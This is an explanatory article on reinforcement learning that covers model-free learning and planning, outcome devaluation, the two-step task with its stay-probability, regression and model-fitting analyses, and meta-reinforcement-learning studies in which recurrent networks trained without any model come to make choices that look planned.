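# How networks trained by model-free reward learning come to behave as if they plan

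## Model-free learning, planning and learning to learn

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, which can be an animal, a person or a computer program, learns to choose well mainly from reward. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists study it with much the same mathematics, and they distinguish two ways of choosing. An agent can favor actions that have led to reward before, or it can work out where each available action would lead and choose on that basis, which is roughly what people mean by planning. In 2016 a group at the AI company DeepMind trained a small neural network with a method of the first kind. After training, with the network's connections fixed, its choices in a laboratory task showed the pattern that psychologists usually take as the sign of planning. Whether the network was planning is a harder question, because the answer depends on a few concepts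 that need exact definitions.

### States, rewards and prediction errors

A *state* is the situation an agent is in, such as a rat's position in a maze. In each state the agent can take one of several *actions*. The action leads to a new state and sometimes to a *reward*, expressed as a number. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. Most formulas multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so distant rewards count for less.

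*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses a small grid in which an agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +50, falling off gives −100, and every ordinary step gives −1. For an agent that moves at random, the squares beside the cliff have a low value even close to the goal, because it often falls. The same squares have a high value for an agent that follows the best route. A state's value therefore depends on the agent's policy.

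A *reward prediction error* is the difference between the reward (or value) that the agent obtained and the one it expected. If the agent moves from state s to state s′ and collects reward r, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V stands for the agent's current estimates. The agent then shifts V(s) by a fraction of the error, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that expected 0.5 and received 1, with nothing further to come, raises its estimate to 0.55. Over many repetitions the error moves backward in time, from the reward itself to the earlier events that predict it. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, and many neuroscientists have since treated dopamine as the brain's prediction error signal. Later findings, Jensen notes, have challenged the simple version of that account and led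 some theorists to extend it to errors about salience and movement.

### Stored values and look-ahead

*Model-free learning* means learning the value of actions directly from rewards, without predicting which state an action leads to. In the textbook form, the agent keeps a number for every action in every state. After it takes an action, it uses the prediction error to correct the number for that action in that state. Choosing an action takes almost no computation, because the agent picks the one with the highest number in its current state, usually with some randomness so that it keeps exploring.

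*Model-based planning* means choosing by predicting the states that each action leads to and valuing the action by those states. The "model" is the agent's set of predictions about what follows what. With one step of look-ahead, the value of an action a is

Q(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) × V(s′)

The agent multiplies the value of each possible next state by the chance that the action leads there, and adds up the results. Suppose a left-hand door opens on a red room nine times in ten and otherwise on a blue one, and a right-hand door does the reverse. If the red room is worth 0.6 and the blue room 0.2, the left door is worth 0.56 and the right door 0.24. If the agent then somehow learns that the blue room is now worth 1.0, the same calculation gives 0.64 for the left door and 0.96 for the right, so the agent prefers the right door before it has opened either one again. A model-free learner's estimate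 for the right door would not change until it had gone through that door and found the outcome better than it predicted.

This flexibility requires more computation. In Jensen's simulations, a planning agent needed fewer attempts than a model-free one to master the cliff grid but took far more computing time per attempt. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the depth of the search.

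An agent that learns from prediction errors is not necessarily model-free. A planner can use them to learn the values of the red and blue rooms and still choose between the doors by look-ahead. It is a planner because its choice uses P(s′ | a), the probability that action a leads to state s′.

Some methods fall between model-free learning and planning. The best known is the successor representation, in which the agent stores, for each state, how often it can expect to visit every other state under its present policy. The agent multiplies those expected visits by the current rewards to get up-to-date values, without searching when it chooses an action. When Jensen moved the goal in the grid and supplied the new rewards, an agent of this kind adapted quickly. But it failed when a large reward appeared somewhere its old policy rarely reached, because the stored visit counts still reflected that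 policy.

### What counts as planning

Cases like this make a strict definition useful. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) uses the one from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, which calls an agent model-based if it uses a model that predicts the future state given the chosen action. In this sense, an agent plans only when it predicts the next state for an action it is considering and uses that prediction to choose.

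That is a narrower condition than knowing the structure of the task. Akam and colleagues give the example of getting from home to work. Someone new to a town may have to think through the streets, but after some years may take one route at rush hour and another at other times. This rule reflects knowledge of the town's two traffic conditions, when each holds, and which route suits each. Yet the driver goes straight from "rush hour" to a route without considering where any street leads. The driver may have arrived at the rule by planning long ago or by years of trial and error, and the morning's choice would look the same either way. A closed bridge would distinguish planning from following the rule, because a driver who can predict where the streets lead could work out a detour, which the rule doesn't include.

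Akam and colleagues grant that an internal estimate of which condition currently holds is itself "a form of world model", and that the distinction between model-free and model-based is probably better seen as a spectrum. They keep the strict definition because it matters in its own right whether an agent predicts the consequences of the action it is considering. Since the definition concerns how an agent makes a choice, two agents can make identical choices while only one of them plans, and this causes most of the difficulty in testing for planning.

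### Outcome devaluation

The older laboratory test for this kind of choice is *outcome devaluation*, in use since at least the early 1980s. An animal learns to press two levers, each for a differently flavored food. The experimenter then makes one food less appealing, for instance by pairing it with illness somewhere away from the levers, and returns the animal to the levers with no food on offer, so that it can't learn what each lever now yields. An animal that predicts what each lever produces will avoid the lever for the devalued food, while one that relies on each lever's stored value will press both as before. Psychologists call the first kind of behavior goal-directed and the second habitual, and commonly equate them with model-based and model-free control. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran a version with 27 mice that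 pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some mice spent two days on the final training schedule and others seven. Before a ten-minute test without rewards, each mouse drank freely for 45 minutes, on one day the flavor it had worked for and on another day the alternative, which controlled for fullness. The two-day mice pressed less after drinking the flavor they had worked for than after drinking the alternative, while the seven-day mice pressed about as much on both days.

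The devaluation test is easier to interpret when the subject changes its behavior than when it does not. An animal that stops working for a spoiled food must have connected the lever with that food, whereas one that keeps pressing may have a habit or may still want the food. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) trained 107 students for either one or three days, then devalued one outcome by making it cost money. The extra training did not change how much the students adjusted. The devaluation tended to have worked less well on those who kept responding, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. Devaluation also yields little data per subject. The two-step task, a later test, is appealing partly because it aims to draw the same distinction from a long run of choices.

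### Recurrent networks: weights and activity

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, its *weight*. A unit's *activity* is a number that the network computes from the unit's inputs and the weights on them. In a feedforward network, activity depends only on the current input. In a *recurrent network* the units also receive the network's own activity from the step before. In its simplest form,

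hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the activity, W and U are the weights, and f is a fixed function. Training changes W and U. Once training stops they are the same at every step, but h goes on changing, and each new value depends on the last.

Activity can therefore carry memory from trial to trial. If the input includes the last action and reward, a reward on the third trial changes the activity on the fourth, which changes the activity on the fifth, and the effect can still influence a choice many trials later. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes another group's navigation experiment in which the goal was in a new place in each episode. A recurrent network took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits within the same episode. A feedforward network did not get faster. The recurrent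 network also received its last action and reward as input, while the feedforward one received only the current image, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of recurrence.

### The outer and inner loops

A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines, or "arms", each with its own unknown chance of paying out. A good player tries both arms for a while and then settles on the better one. Wang and colleagues used this task as the first test of what they called deep meta-reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode, they reset the network's activity and drew a payout chance for each arm at random between 0 and 1. Both chances then stayed fixed for 100 trials. The network had 48 recurrent units. It received its last action, the last reward and the trial number as inputs, and it produced a probability of choosing each arm and an estimate of future reward.

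They adjusted the weights with a method called advantage actor-critic, which changes them roughly in proportion to

(R − V) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the reward that followed an action, V is the network's own estimate beforehand, and the last term is the direction in weight space that makes the action likelier. Actions that turn out better than expected become more probable, and disappointing ones less so. Jensen's derivation makes clear why this counts as model-free. The probability of a whole episode combines the environment's chances of moving between states and paying out with the network's chances of picking each action. Only the latter depend on the weights, so the environment's part drops out when one differentiates. The rule works from the states and rewards that actually occurred and involves no prediction of where an action will lead.

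After 20,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights by setting the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes. The network still adapted to each new pair of arms. They scored it by regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse arm, and averaged the best five runs from 100 randomly drawn training settings, so the figures show what the method can achieve but are a poor guide to a typical run. Those networks had lower regret than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than the Gittins index, the optimal method for this problem. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs but kept it in the training rule, performance fell to chance, so the network needed its rewards as input to adapt within an episode. Jensen repeated the experiment on a similar bandit and tracked the network's activity, which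 began every episode at the same point and drifted to different regions depending on how much reward the arms gave.

Learning happens here on two timescales. The *outer loop* is the slow change of the weights in training, over thousands of episodes. The *inner loop* is the fast adaptation within a single episode, which happens through the network's activity and continues when the weights are fixed. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, or learning to learn, slow reward learning over many related tasks shapes a network that can learn quickly within each one. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reserves "meta-training" for the outer loop and "adaptation" for the inner loop.

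### What "model-free" describes

Here "model-free" describes the outer loop, the rule that changes the weights, and not necessarily what the trained network computes. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that when a recurrent network is trained by model-free reward learning, its inner loop can have very different properties from the algorithm that produced it.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of such a difference in another bandit, where the payout chances changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. They fitted a simple prediction-error rule to the frozen network's choices and estimated its learning rate separately for blocks of slow and fast episodes. The estimate was higher when the chances changed quickly, which is sensible because old outcomes then go out of date sooner. The learning rate for the weights was zero throughout. The training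 tasks also affected the inner loop. Networks trained on pairs of arms whose chances always summed to one did better on such pairs than networks trained on unrelated arms, but worse when the arms were unrelated.

The outer loop can be supervised training instead of reward learning. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that are trained this way and whose inner loop still behaves like reinforcement learning.

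These bandit experiments can show that the inner and outer loops differ, but they cannot show planning, because pulling an arm does not lead to a new state for the agent to predict. Detecting planning requires a task in which different actions lead to different states.

Even there, more than one computation could explain the trained network's choices. Once the weights are frozen, the probability of each action is a fixed function of everything that has happened so far in the episode. A network could compute that function by predicting where each action leads, or by tracking a few informative facts about recent trials and applying a learned rule to them, as the commuter does with the clock. Model-free training favors whichever computation earns reward and is easiest to learn. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network used something like the commuter's method in the two-step task. They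 also cited work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, which computes values by working back through a model. They took this as a sign that more varied training could produce something closer to real planning.

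## The two-step task and how choices in it are read

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, introduced the two-step task to measure model-based and model-free choice in the same series of decisions. Outcome values shift slightly on every trial, rather than changing once as in devaluation, so one session contains a couple of hundred small tests.

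### The original task

On each trial the player makes two choices. The first is between actions A and B. Action A leads to second-step state *a* on 70% of trials and to state *b* on the other 30%, and action B has the opposite odds. The more likely result is called the *common transition* and the less likely one the *rare transition*. Each second-step state has its own two options, and the one the player picks pays either a coin or nothing.

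The transition odds stay fixed, but the four payout chances drift independently, so the player has to keep learning which options are good. On every trial, each chance takes a random step with a standard deviation of 0.025 and turns back when it reaches 0.25 or 0.75. Daw and colleagues also expected the constant change to keep people planning, whereas a stable task might let them settle into a habit.

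In their version, the first-step options were Tibetan characters, which meant nothing to the participants, and color marked the two second-step states. The researchers told participants that the payout chances would change but the transitions would not. They also said that each character led mainly to one of the two states, but left participants to learn which.

Rare transitions make it possible to tell model-free learning from planning. Suppose the player chooses A, reaches *b* through a rare transition, and wins a coin there. A model-free learner credits A with the reward, so it becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner raises its estimate of the value of *b*, which B usually leads to, so it becomes more likely to switch to B.

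### The reduced task

Akam and colleagues simplified the task in 2015. They reasoned that animals tend to abandon a demanding strategy if it earns little more than an easy one, so they wanted a version in which good choices were clearly better. In their *reduced two-step task*, the common transition has a probability of 0.8 and the rare one 0.2. Each second-step state has a single action, so the first choice is the only one. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The better first action therefore depends only on which state is currently more likely to give a reward, which is hidden from the animal.

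### The learning rules

Write Q(A) for the value of the first action, V(s) for the value of what the player chose in second-step state s, r for the outcome (1 for a reward, 0 for none) and α for the learning rate. After a trial that began with action A and passed through state s, the standard model-free learner makes two changes:

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α[V(s) − Q(A)] + αλ[r − V(s)]

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r − V(s)]

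The first line contains two reward prediction errors, V(s) − Q(A) on arrival in the second-step state and r − V(s) when the outcome appears. The *eligibility parameter* λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the outcome's error passes back to the first action. If λ is 1, V(s) cancels out and the first line becomes Q(A) + α[r − Q(A)], so the second-step state has no effect on the update to Q(A). If λ is 0, the outcome changes only V(s), and Q(A) moves toward the new V(s) the next time the first action leads to that state.

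The planner learns V(s) by the same rule. At the first step it values each action by look-ahead, which here means adding up two terms:

Q(A) = P(a | A) V(a) + P(b | A) V(b)

In the original task, where each state has two options, the planner uses the higher of their values as the state's value.

Daw and colleagues also fitted a hybrid, in which a person runs both calculations and mixes the results:

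Q(A) = w Q_planner(A) + (1 − w) Q_model-free(A)

A weight w of 0 means purely model-free choice, and a weight of 1 means pure planning. All these models turn values into choices with the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ). When β is 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the player picks the higher value more reliably. Most versions add a term for *perseveration*, a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its outcome.

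### One trial, worked through

In one example of the reduced task, every value is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and λ is 1. The player chooses A, a rare transition leads to state *b*, and a reward follows.

The model-free learner raises Q(A) to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. Q(B) stays at 0.5, so the learner prefers to repeat A.

The planner raises V(*b*) to 0.75 and leaves V(*a*) at 0.5. Its value for A is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55, and its value for B is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70, so it prefers to switch to B.

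A hybrid player favors A if w is below 0.625 and B if w is above it. If λ were 0, the model-free learner would still value both actions at 0.5, because the reward would have changed only its value for *b*.

With β at 5, the setting that Akam and colleagues gave their simulated planner, the same arithmetic gives the probability of repeating A after each of the four possible trials:

| What followed action A | Model-free learner (λ = 1) | Planner |
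|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.22 | 0.68 |

For the model-free learner only the reward matters. For the planner, a rare transition reverses the effect of the reward.

### Stay probabilities

The most common analysis of real data calculates the *stay probability*, which is how often the player repeats the first action on the next trial, for each of the four combinations of transition and outcome. Researchers usually read a general effect of reward as a sign of model-free learning and a *transition-outcome interaction* as a sign of planning. In this interaction, reward makes staying more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one.

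A logistic regression puts numbers on both effects. With reward and common transitions coded as +1, and no reward and rare transitions as −1, it takes the form

log odds of staying = b₀ + b₁ × reward + b₂ × transition + b₃ × (reward × transition)

The coefficient b₁ measures the effect of reward, b₃ measures the interaction, and b₀ measures perseveration. In the example above, the model-free learner has a b₁ of 1.25 and the planner has a b₃ of 0.75, and every other coefficient is zero. An even mixture of the two has a b₁ of about 0.63 and a b₃ of about 0.38. The planning effect is smaller even though the weights are equal, because the uncertain transitions shrink the difference between the planner's two values. The two coefficients therefore do not directly give the proportions of the mixture.

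Researchers also use the coefficients to score individuals. *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence*, for example, uses each participant's interaction coefficient to measure model-based control and their reward coefficient to measure model-free control.

The example started from equal values, but in a real session the player usually favors one action before the trial begins, and this can distort the comparison.

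### Lagged regression

If a player learns gradually, their choices should depend on events from several trials ago. A *lagged regression* tests for this, using a separate predictor for each of the four combinations of transition and outcome on each of several past trials. For example, the coefficient for "rewarded, rare" at a lag of two measures how much a reward after a rare transition two trials ago makes the player more likely to repeat the action they chose then.

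Akam and colleagues ran this analysis on simulated players. For a model-free learner with λ at 1, past rewards encouraged repeating the first action whatever the transition. For the planner, rewards after common transitions and failures after rare ones encouraged repetition, and the other two combinations discouraged it. For both players, the effects faded smoothly the further back the trial was, because of the learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, each new outcome in a state halves the influence of the older ones. For a model-free learner with λ at 0, the effects did not fade smoothly, because second-step outcomes influence the first action only after a delay.

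The lagged regression is meant to distinguish this kind of gradual learning from a fixed reaction to the last trial, which would produce an effect only at a lag of one.

### Fitting whole models

The remaining method fits a model to the entire sequence of choices. The researcher runs the model through the events a participant experienced and records the probability it assigns to the participant's choice on each trial. The product of these probabilities is the *likelihood*, and a search finds the parameter values, including w, that maximize it. The researcher can then compare the hybrid with pure planning and pure model-free learning, usually with a penalty for extra parameters, because a more flexible model always fits at least as well as a simpler one nested within it.

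Model fitting is meant to show which strategy fits best and to estimate the mixture of strategies, expressed as a weight w. Both results need checking. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated the choices of 200 players with known parameters in a redesigned version of the task, then tried to recover the parameters from those choices. The true and recovered values of w correlated at 0.68, which is good enough for comparing groups but leaves a good deal of error in any one person's score.

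The conclusion also depends on which models are compared. Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, fitted data from 23 people with the hybrid and with a family of models based on active inference, a theory in which an agent values information as well as reward. They combined both kinds with a model of reaction times. The active inference models fitted about nine in ten participants better. Like the planner, these models weight the second-step states by their transition probabilities. They include a tendency to repeat the first action but no model-free value for it. If such a model is right, some of what the hybrid attributes to model-free learning has another source. The procedure correctly identified the hybrid every time the choices were simulated from it, so a bias against the hybrid is unlikely to explain the result. But this is a single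 small dataset, and the hybrid is still a common baseline. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a version with only α, β and w as a baseline.

### What people did

Daw and colleagues tested 17 healthy adults, who each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. People repeated their first choice more often after a reward (p < 0.00000001), and the effect of the reward depended on the transition (p < 0.00005). They also tended to repeat choices regardless of what had happened. The effect of reward was reliably positive in 14 of the 17 people, the interaction between reward and transition in 10, and both in seven.

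The fitted hybrid gave a median w of 0.39, so planning carried 39% of the weight and model-free values 61%. The median λ was 0.57, so the model-free value of the first choice depended on both the outcome itself and the value of the second-step state. Pooled over all participants, the hybrid fitted better than either strategy alone, which is strong evidence of some planning in the group as a whole. In individual likelihood ratio tests, the hybrid was favored over pure planning in 14 people but over pure model-free learning in only five, so most individuals' data were not enough to prove that they planned.

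Kool and colleagues found the same pattern, an effect of reward and an interaction, in a much larger sample of about 200 people who each played 125 trials of the original task online. The median w was lower, at 0.27. One of their two penalized measures of fit favored the hybrid, and the other favored pure model-free learning. They kept the hybrid, partly for consistency with earlier work.

Both marks have other possible explanations. As Morris and Cushman explain in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019), a planner who commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance can produce the reward effect without model-free learning, and some simple strategies can produce the interaction without planning.

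### Signals in the striatum

The brain scans tested a prediction about the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that receives dopamine. Activity there reliably follows reward prediction errors, and most researchers assumed that these errors came from a separate model-free system. If so, the activity should not reflect the transition odds, even in people whose choices take them into account.

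Daw and colleagues computed two series of prediction errors for each participant, one from model-free values and one from the planner's values. The difference between the two explained some of the striatal signal that the model-free errors had left unexplained, on both sides of the brain. This planning component tended to be larger in people whose choices were fitted with a higher w (r² = 0.28). In a separate analysis of activity at the start of each trial, the transition-outcome interaction was not significant on average, but it was again larger in people with a higher w (r² = 0.32).

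They concluded that the two kinds of value are more closely integrated than the standard account allowed. They proposed, as one possibility, that errors based on a planner's predictions train a model-free system, which would in effect store the planner's recommendations and carry them out later without further planning. A choice could then reflect knowledge of the transitions even though the person did not look ahead when making it.

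The striatal result is now in dispute. *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023) identifies flaws that probably made earlier reports of mixed signals spurious, and reports that more appropriate analyses show no model-free errors in the ventral striatum. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex and striatum*, recorded from neurons and did find signs of both kinds of learning in the striatum. The 2011 correlations came from brain scans of 17 people. Such scans measure blood oxygen, which reflects several kinds of neural activity and cannot isolate dopamine, so the correlations are weaker evidence for a mixture of strategies than the choices are.

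### Why planning hardly pays in the original task

Akam and colleagues found in simulations of the original task that planning, despite the effort it takes, brought no more reward than model-free learning. They tuned each kind of player to collect as many rewards as it could over sessions of 10,000 trials. The model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than a player that chose at random at the first step and learned only at the second. A player that chose at random at both steps won on 50%.

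A rough calculation explains the tie. If the payout chances are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the best option in one state beats the best option in the other by about 0.13 on average. Choosing the right first action instead of the wrong one raises the chance of reaching the better state from 0.3 to 0.7, which adds about 0.4 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 rewards per trial, or five per hundred trials. Even a player who knew all four payout chances would gain only half that over choosing the first action by coin toss.

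In the reduced task, the right first action is rewarded with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the wrong one with probability 0.32. The tuned planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials, close to the 68% maximum, and the tuned model-free learner on 59.4%. The model-free learner does worse because a reward after a rare transition strengthens the wrong action. It also updates only the action it took, while the planner updates its estimates for both actions after every outcome.

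### A task that rewards planning

Kool and colleagues showed that the tie in the original task did not depend on the players' parameter settings. They simulated hybrid players over a wide range of learning rates and values of β, raised w from 0 to 1 in each case, and found that the reward rate barely changed. They traced this to five features of the task.

Because the payout chances stay between 0.25 and 0.75, two options differ by only about 0.17 on average. The chances also drift so slowly that a model-free learner can keep up. A planner often ends up in a state it did not choose because of rare transitions. With two options in each state, both states usually contain a fairly good one, so it matters less which state the player reaches. The player also learns little about an option's payout chance from a single win or loss.

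Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations of changes to these five features. Changing any one alone did little to strengthen the link between planning and reward, but changing all five strengthened it by a factor of about 230.

The redesigned task includes all five changes. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other always flies to a purple one. Each planet has a single alien, who gives between −4 and +5 points, and the amounts drift quickly. The task has no rare transitions, so it needs a different test for planning. A planner knows where all four ships fly, so after a good result on the red planet it will favor the ship that goes there in either pair. A model-free learner has to learn the value of each ship separately, so a good result with one pair teaches it nothing about the other.

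Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online, assigned about half to each task, and analyzed 381 after exclusions. The median w was 0.48 in the redesigned task and 0.27 in the original. People with a higher w earned more in the redesigned task (r = 0.55), but the link was weak and not significant in the original (r = 0.10). The fitted line for the redesigned task rose from 0.58 points per trial at a w of 0 to 1.25 at a w of 1.

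The higher w suggests that people plan more when planning earns more reward, but the two tasks differ in other ways. Kool and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic transitions or the threat of losing points might prompt more planning regardless of that benefit. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* offers a cleaner comparison, because the stakes varied from trial to trial within each task. In the redesigned task, w was higher on high-stakes trials than on low-stakes ones (medians of 0.87 and 0.65, p = 0.002). In the original task, w did not differ significantly (p = 0.63), although people chose more consistently when the stakes were high, so they had noticed the stakes.

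A drawback of the redesigned task is that simulated model-free learners and hybrids produce similar stay probabilities, so researchers have to rely on model fitting to tell them apart. The model also fit people's choices imperfectly. After a reward, people who started the next trial from the other pair of ships returned to the same planet less often than even a pure model-free simulation predicted. Kool and colleagues suspect that people forget some of the values, since the task has more items than they can easily hold in mind.

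Researchers now mix features from the different versions. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* describes a task with spaceships and points from −4 to +5, but also rare transitions 20% of the time and two options on each planet. Values of w from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

Kool and colleagues also examined the reduced task of Akam and colleagues. They agreed that planning earns more reward there, but found that the benefit was large mainly for players with low learning rates and consistent choices. They were also concerned that the payout odds swap in regular blocks, because a player might learn to predict the blocks, which would make its choices harder to interpret. In their own task, payoffs drift at random, so players cannot fully anticipate them.

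## How model-free training yields choices that look planned

In 2016 Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a version of the reduced two-step task and found that its choices followed the pattern expected of a planner. Two years later, much the same group used the task again, with longer episodes and a closer analysis. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018) also made the result part of a theory of how the brain learns from reward. The two studies used nearly the same small network and training rule, and nobody designed any part of either network to look ahead.

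### Inputs, memory and outputs

At every time step the network receives the current observation, its last action and the last reward. The observation is a row of zeros with a one marking the current state, the last action has the same format, and the reward is a single number. The 2016 network also received the number of the current step.

These inputs feed 48 units of a kind called long short-term memory, or LSTM. A plain recurrent network computes its activity afresh at each step, so it can hold on to a fact only if its weights copy that fact very precisely. An LSTM unit has a separate store, the *cell state*, which carries over from one step to the next by default. In outline,

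cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × zₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the cell state, z is new content that the unit computes from the inputs and the units' previous outputs, and h is what the unit passes on. The multipliers f, i and o are *gates* with values between 0 and 1, which the network computes at every step from the same information. A unit with f at 1 and i at 0 keeps its content unchanged. With f at 0.9 and no new content, about 35% is left after ten steps. Training sets the weights used to compute the gates, so it determines which events the network stores and how fast they fade.

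The network has two outputs, both computed from the same 48 units. The *policy* output is a number for each action. The softmax rule turns these numbers into probabilities, and the program samples an action from them. The *value* output is a single number, V, which estimates the discounted reward still to come. Because the outputs share these units, anything that training adds to the memory to improve one is also available to the other.

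### The training rule

The full version of advantage actor-critic, the training method in both studies, adds two terms to the policy update described earlier. At each step the program changes the weights in the direction

δₜ × ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) + βᵥ × δₜ × ∇V(sₜ) + βₑ × ∇H(π)

with

δₜ = Rₜ − V(sₜ)

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)

R is the *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, using the network's own estimate for rewards beyond the end of the recorded stretch. If V was 2.0 and R was 2.5, the error δ is 0.5.

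The first term, the policy term, works as before. The value term uses the same δ to move V toward the return, here from 2.0 toward 2.5. H is the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. For two actions it is about 0.69 at an even split, 0.33 at nine to one and 0 when the choice is certain. Raising it keeps the network trying both actions early in training, before it has learned which habits earn reward. The 2018 work used a discount factor γ of 0.9 and set both βᵥ and βₑ to 0.05, so the policy term dominated.

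The program obtains these gradients by *backpropagation through time*. It works backward through the recorded steps and calculates how each weight, at each earlier step, contributed to the later outputs. If the network made a good choice on trial 7 partly because a gate had opened on trial 6 and stored an outcome, the update strengthens the weights that opened the gate. Reinforcing actions can therefore also train the network to remember past outcomes.

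The two added terms leave the training model-free, because V predicts only reward and neither term asks the network to predict the next state.

### One episode, in training and at test

In the 2018 version, the program starts each episode by setting the network's activity to a standard pattern and selecting which second-step state is currently more rewarding. Each trial opens with a fixation signal, to which the network must give a particular response. The network then chooses between the two first-step actions. It loses a point for an invalid response.

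Suppose the network chooses A and a rare transition takes it to state *b*, where it earns a reward. The observation shows *b* on arrival, but the reward appears in the input only on the following step. To use the reward, the network's activity must still contain a trace of where the reward came from. Because the first-step observation is the same on every trial, any change in the probability of choosing A from one trial to the next can only come through the network's activity and its inputs about recent events.

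During training the program also changes the weights in small steps, with a learning rate of 0.0007. The network plays 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, a million trials in total. For testing, the program keeps the weights fixed and runs 300 more episodes.

In 2016, Wang and colleagues also withheld the reward from the network's input, and performance fell to chance, as it had in the bandit task. The transitions in this task do not depend on which state yields reward, so without the reward input, the observations and actions carry no information about which state that is. The control can't distinguish planning from other strategies, which would need the rewards just as much.

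### The two designs and what the networks did

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Common and rare transitions | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Reward odds in the better and worse state | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Which state is better | Drawn for each episode, then fixed | 2.5% chance of switching on every trial |
| Trials per episode | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of reward after the right first action | 0.70 | 0.74 |
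| Chance of reward after the wrong first action | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The last two rows follow from the others. For example, the right first action in the 2018 design is rewarded with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Random choices are rewarded half the time in both designs, so a player can gain far more from a good strategy in the 2018 design than in the original task of Daw and colleagues. The 2018 design also avoids the problem Kool and colleagues raised about regular blocks, because a switch can happen on any trial and players therefore have no schedule to learn.

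Wang and colleagues calculated stay probabilities from the 2016 network's choices and described the result as "a perfectly model-based profile". The choices showed the transition-outcome interaction and no general effect of reward.

In 2018, Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting point, and compared them with rats that Kevin Miller and colleagues had taught the same task. The networks' stay probabilities had the same form as those of six rats. In a lagged regression over the five most recent trials, with data from 21 rats, the networks' choices again had the form associated with model-based control. Wang and Kurth-Nelson used network settings that had worked in related tasks, with minor changes to make learning reliable, and did not fit them to the rats' data. This makes the resemblance more informative than a fitted curve would be.

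The effects of earlier trials on the rats' choices rule out a fixed reaction to the last trial. But an agent that gradually estimates which state gives more reward also produces these effects, and it doesn't need to predict where its actions lead. The pattern therefore doesn't rule out a model-free mechanism, contrary to the researchers' argument.

### Why maximizing reward favors this pattern

The behavior follows from the task once one asks what a player would have to do to collect the most reward. Let p be the probability that state *a* is the better one, given everything that has happened so far in the episode. In the 2018 design a reward in *a* is nine times as likely if *a* is the better state (0.9 against 0.1). So is a missing reward in *b*. Either event multiplies the odds in favor of *a* by nine. A missing reward in *a*, or a reward in *b*, divides them by nine. The player then allows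 for a possible switch before the next trial, which moves p slightly toward one half:

p ← 0.95p + 0.025

Since A usually leads to *a*, the best choice is A when p is above one half and B when it is below. Suppose the player has just chosen A. A reward after a common transition and no reward after a rare one both count in favor of *a*, so they favor repeating A. The other two outcomes favor switching to B. This pattern is called the transition-outcome interaction.

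The same calculation explains why the best response to the last trial depends on the trials before it. Starting from p = 0.5, one reward in *a* raises p to 0.88 for the next trial, and a second raises it to 0.96. If A then leads by a rare transition to *b*, and *b* gives a reward, p drops to 0.72, which still favors A. Another outcome against *a* would lower p to 0.24, and the player should switch to B only then.

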